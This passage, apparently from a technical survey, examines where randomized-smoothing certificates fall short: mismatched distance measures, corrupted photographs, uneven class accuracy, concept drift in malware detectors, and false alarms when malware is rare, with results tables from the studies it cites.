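A certificate for one measure of distance may cover very little under another. Cullen and colleagues give a rule for converting between measures in the same family as L2. For example, suppose an ImageNet picture has a certified L2 radius of 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. If the attacker is limited in the sum of all the changes, the certificate covers a sum of up to 0.5, because the L2 distance never exceeds that sum. If the attacker may change every value by the same amount, the certificate covers a change of only a third of a grey level per value.

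The mismatch is worse between measures that count changes and measures that add up their sizes. An attacker needs only one kind of change that a certificate leaves out. The same L2 certificate doesn't cover changing a single value from 0 to 1. Conversely, Levine and Feizi's typical ImageNet certificate covers any change to 16 pixels, however large, but not brightening the whole picture by one grey level, which changes all 50,176 pixels.

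A developer could compute several certificates for different measures, but each may need its own kind of random alteration, which would take time and reduce accuracy.

Uncertified defences can have a similar problem. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested malware detectors against two types of attack and found that defences designed for one type gave no protection against the other.

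### Photographs in bad weather

The Gaussian theorem applies to any input, so a certificate for a foggy photograph is as valid as one for a clear photograph. The certificate covers small changes to the foggy photograph but doesn't guarantee that the clear version would get the same label. The base classifier may also make more mistakes on foggy photographs, or its votes may be more divided, and more divided votes give a smaller radius.

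*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) measured this with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The table shows the average certified radius, with wrong answers counted as zero. "Weather and light" covers fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast, while "fine detail" covers three kinds of noise, pixelation and JPEG compression. The average over all corruptions also includes blur and distortion.

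| Images | Training | Uncorrupted | All corruptions | Weather and light | Fine detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise only | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.301 | 0.435 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise and consistency | 0.535 | 0.439 | 0.346 | 0.520 |
| CIFAR-10 | FourierMix | 0.535 | 0.460 | 0.384 | 0.521 |
| ImageNet | Noise only | 0.600 | 0.256 | 0.155 | 0.385 |
| ImageNet | Noise and consistency | 0.736 | 0.395 | 0.220 | 0.581 |
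| ImageNet | FourierMix | 0.750 | 0.397 | 0.239 | 0.567 |

With standard noise training, the average radius on ImageNet fell by 57% over all corruptions and by 74% for weather and light corruptions. Wrong answers and smaller radii both lower the average.

Sun and colleagues trace the weakness to the noise used in training. Most of the variation in a photograph is gradual, as in a sky that slowly gets lighter. Gaussian noise is equally strong at coarse and fine scales, so relative to the photograph it mainly disturbs fine detail. Training with it makes the network robust to those disturbances but does little to prepare it for gradual changes such as fog. Uncertified networks trained for robustness still classified the corrupted pictures well, so the pictures were not simply too difficult.

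Sun and colleagues propose FourierMix, a training method that varies the images at all scales. They combine it with consistency training, which rewards the network for giving similar outputs on different altered copies of the same image. On ImageNet, consistency training alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement. With both methods, the average radius is still 47% lower on corrupted photographs than on ordinary ones.

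### Uneven losses between classes

Smoothing can also affect some classes much more than others. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, measured accuracy on each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes for networks trained on noisy images.

| Sigma | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | Average radius, all images | Average radius, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
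| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 0.38 | 1.40 |

An unsmoothed network's accuracy ranged from 78% to 96% across classes, a gap of 18 points. With smoothing at a sigma of 1, the gap was 52 points. In one example at this noise level, the smoothed classifier recognised 68% of ships but only 22% of cats. Reporting radii for correct answers only can be misleading, because that average (last column) keeps rising even when the classifier hardly recognises some classes.

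The cause is partly geometric. Suppose one class occupies the range from −1 to 1 on a line and another class occupies the rest. When sigma is 0.5, 95% of the noisy copies of the centre point stay inside the range, and when sigma is 1, 68% do. When sigma is 1.5, slightly fewer than half do, so the smoothed classifier never returns the inner class, even though the base classifier is right everywhere.

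In images, noise can leave a region in thousands of directions, so this can happen at a much lower sigma. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives a limit for a class whose region fits inside a ball of radius R. With K classes and N values per image, the region disappears at the latest when sigma reaches

R × √(K/N).

For CIFAR-10, a region that fits inside a ball of radius R disappears by a sigma of about 0.057 × R, or 0.57 for a radius of 10. Real classes may have regions of other shapes, but Mohapatra and colleagues prove that some regions that are open on one side also shrink.

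Training on noisy images reduces the imbalance without removing it. Without such training, more than three quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes had an accuracy of zero at a sigma of 0.5. But this training teaches the network to label individual noisy copies correctly, which is not quite the same as getting the majority vote right for every class. Mohapatra and colleagues construct examples in which noise training enlarges one class at the expense of another.

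### Programs that change over time

Malware detectors gradually become less effective as new programs differ more and more from those in the training data, a problem called *concept drift*. Harmless programs change too. Saha and colleagues suggest that software updates for newer versions of Windows may help explain why an older, undefended MalConv flagged so many of the harmless programs they collected in 2022.

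Their own test of window voting doesn't measure drift over several years, although their data came from 2017, 2020 and 2022. They tested only on files from the 2022 collection, but they had trained on 70% of that collection. Giri and colleagues split their files at random, which also mixes old and new programs.

Gibert and colleagues ordered their files by date, but the BODMAS collection covers only 14 months. Their chunk-voting detector showed no sign of decline over that period. Its accuracy was 94.36% on the validation files and 96.06% on the even newer test files. They measured certified accuracy on the same test files, so the certificates also remained useful over a gap of some months.

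Ponte and colleagues trained detectors on programs from 2017 or earlier and tested them on 125,921 files dated from January 2019 to April 2022. The table gives their F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Files from the training period | Files from 2019 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv, undefended | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| MalConv, deleted bytes | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| MalConv, windows | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| MalConv, chunks | 0.94 | 0.45 |
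| BBDnn, undefended | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| BBDnn, deleted bytes | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| BBDnn, chunks | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Decision trees on EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 |

Smoothed and undefended detectors both did much worse on the later files. The choice of base network mattered more than smoothing, which made little consistent difference. Ponte and colleagues suggest that chunk voting may resist drift by giving more weight to the headers, which change less than the rest of a program. But undefended BBDnn did slightly better than its chunk-voting version, so the table doesn't support the idea that voting helps.

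Time may not explain the whole drop. The later files come from a different collection, and the best detectors' scores fluctuated between four-month periods instead of falling steadily. The dates also come from the files themselves, where malware authors can forge them. Ponte and colleagues removed implausible dates but couldn't detect every forgery.

The test doesn't show what happened to the certified radii, because Ponte and colleagues computed no certificates.

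Developers usually address drift by retraining the detector on recent files. This produces a different base classifier, so they have to measure certified accuracy again, and certificates issued for the old version no longer apply.

Protection against attacks doesn't necessarily help with drift, or vice versa. *REPLICANT* (2026), which did not use smoothing, compared remedies for both problems over three years. Active learning, which updates a detector with selected new files, gave the best detection over time, but attackers with full knowledge still succeeded 98.2% of the time. Adversarial training reduced the attack success rate to almost zero but did little against drift. Combining the two improved detection over time, but about 20% of attacks then succeeded.

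### False alarms when malware is rare

Most of the malware test sets contain roughly equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, but malware may be rare among the files a detector scans in use. Suppose a detector scans 100,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. If it catches all the malware but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless files, it raises 100 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only 9% of its alarms are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

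At the 0.5% false-positive rate that Huang and colleagues used, there would be about five false alarms for each malicious file. At the older MalConv's 12.22% rate on new harmless programs, there would be about 122.

Certificates can't separate true alarms from false ones, because a harmless file that the detector flags can also have a large certified radius. Huang and colleagues protected malicious verdicts by lowering the share of malicious votes needed for an alarm, which also makes false alarms harder to overturn.

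Overall accuracy is also a poor guide when malware is this rare. A detector that called every file benign would have a clean accuracy of 99.9%, and its certified accuracy could be just as high, but it would catch no malware. Developers therefore need to report the share of malware detected and the false alarm rate separately.

Very low false alarm rates are also hard to measure. In this example, the rate would have to be about 0.1% to bring false alarms down to one per malicious file. The Sleipnir2 test set contains roughly 7,000 harmless files, so that rate would mean about seven false alarms, and a few more or fewer by chance would change the estimate considerably.
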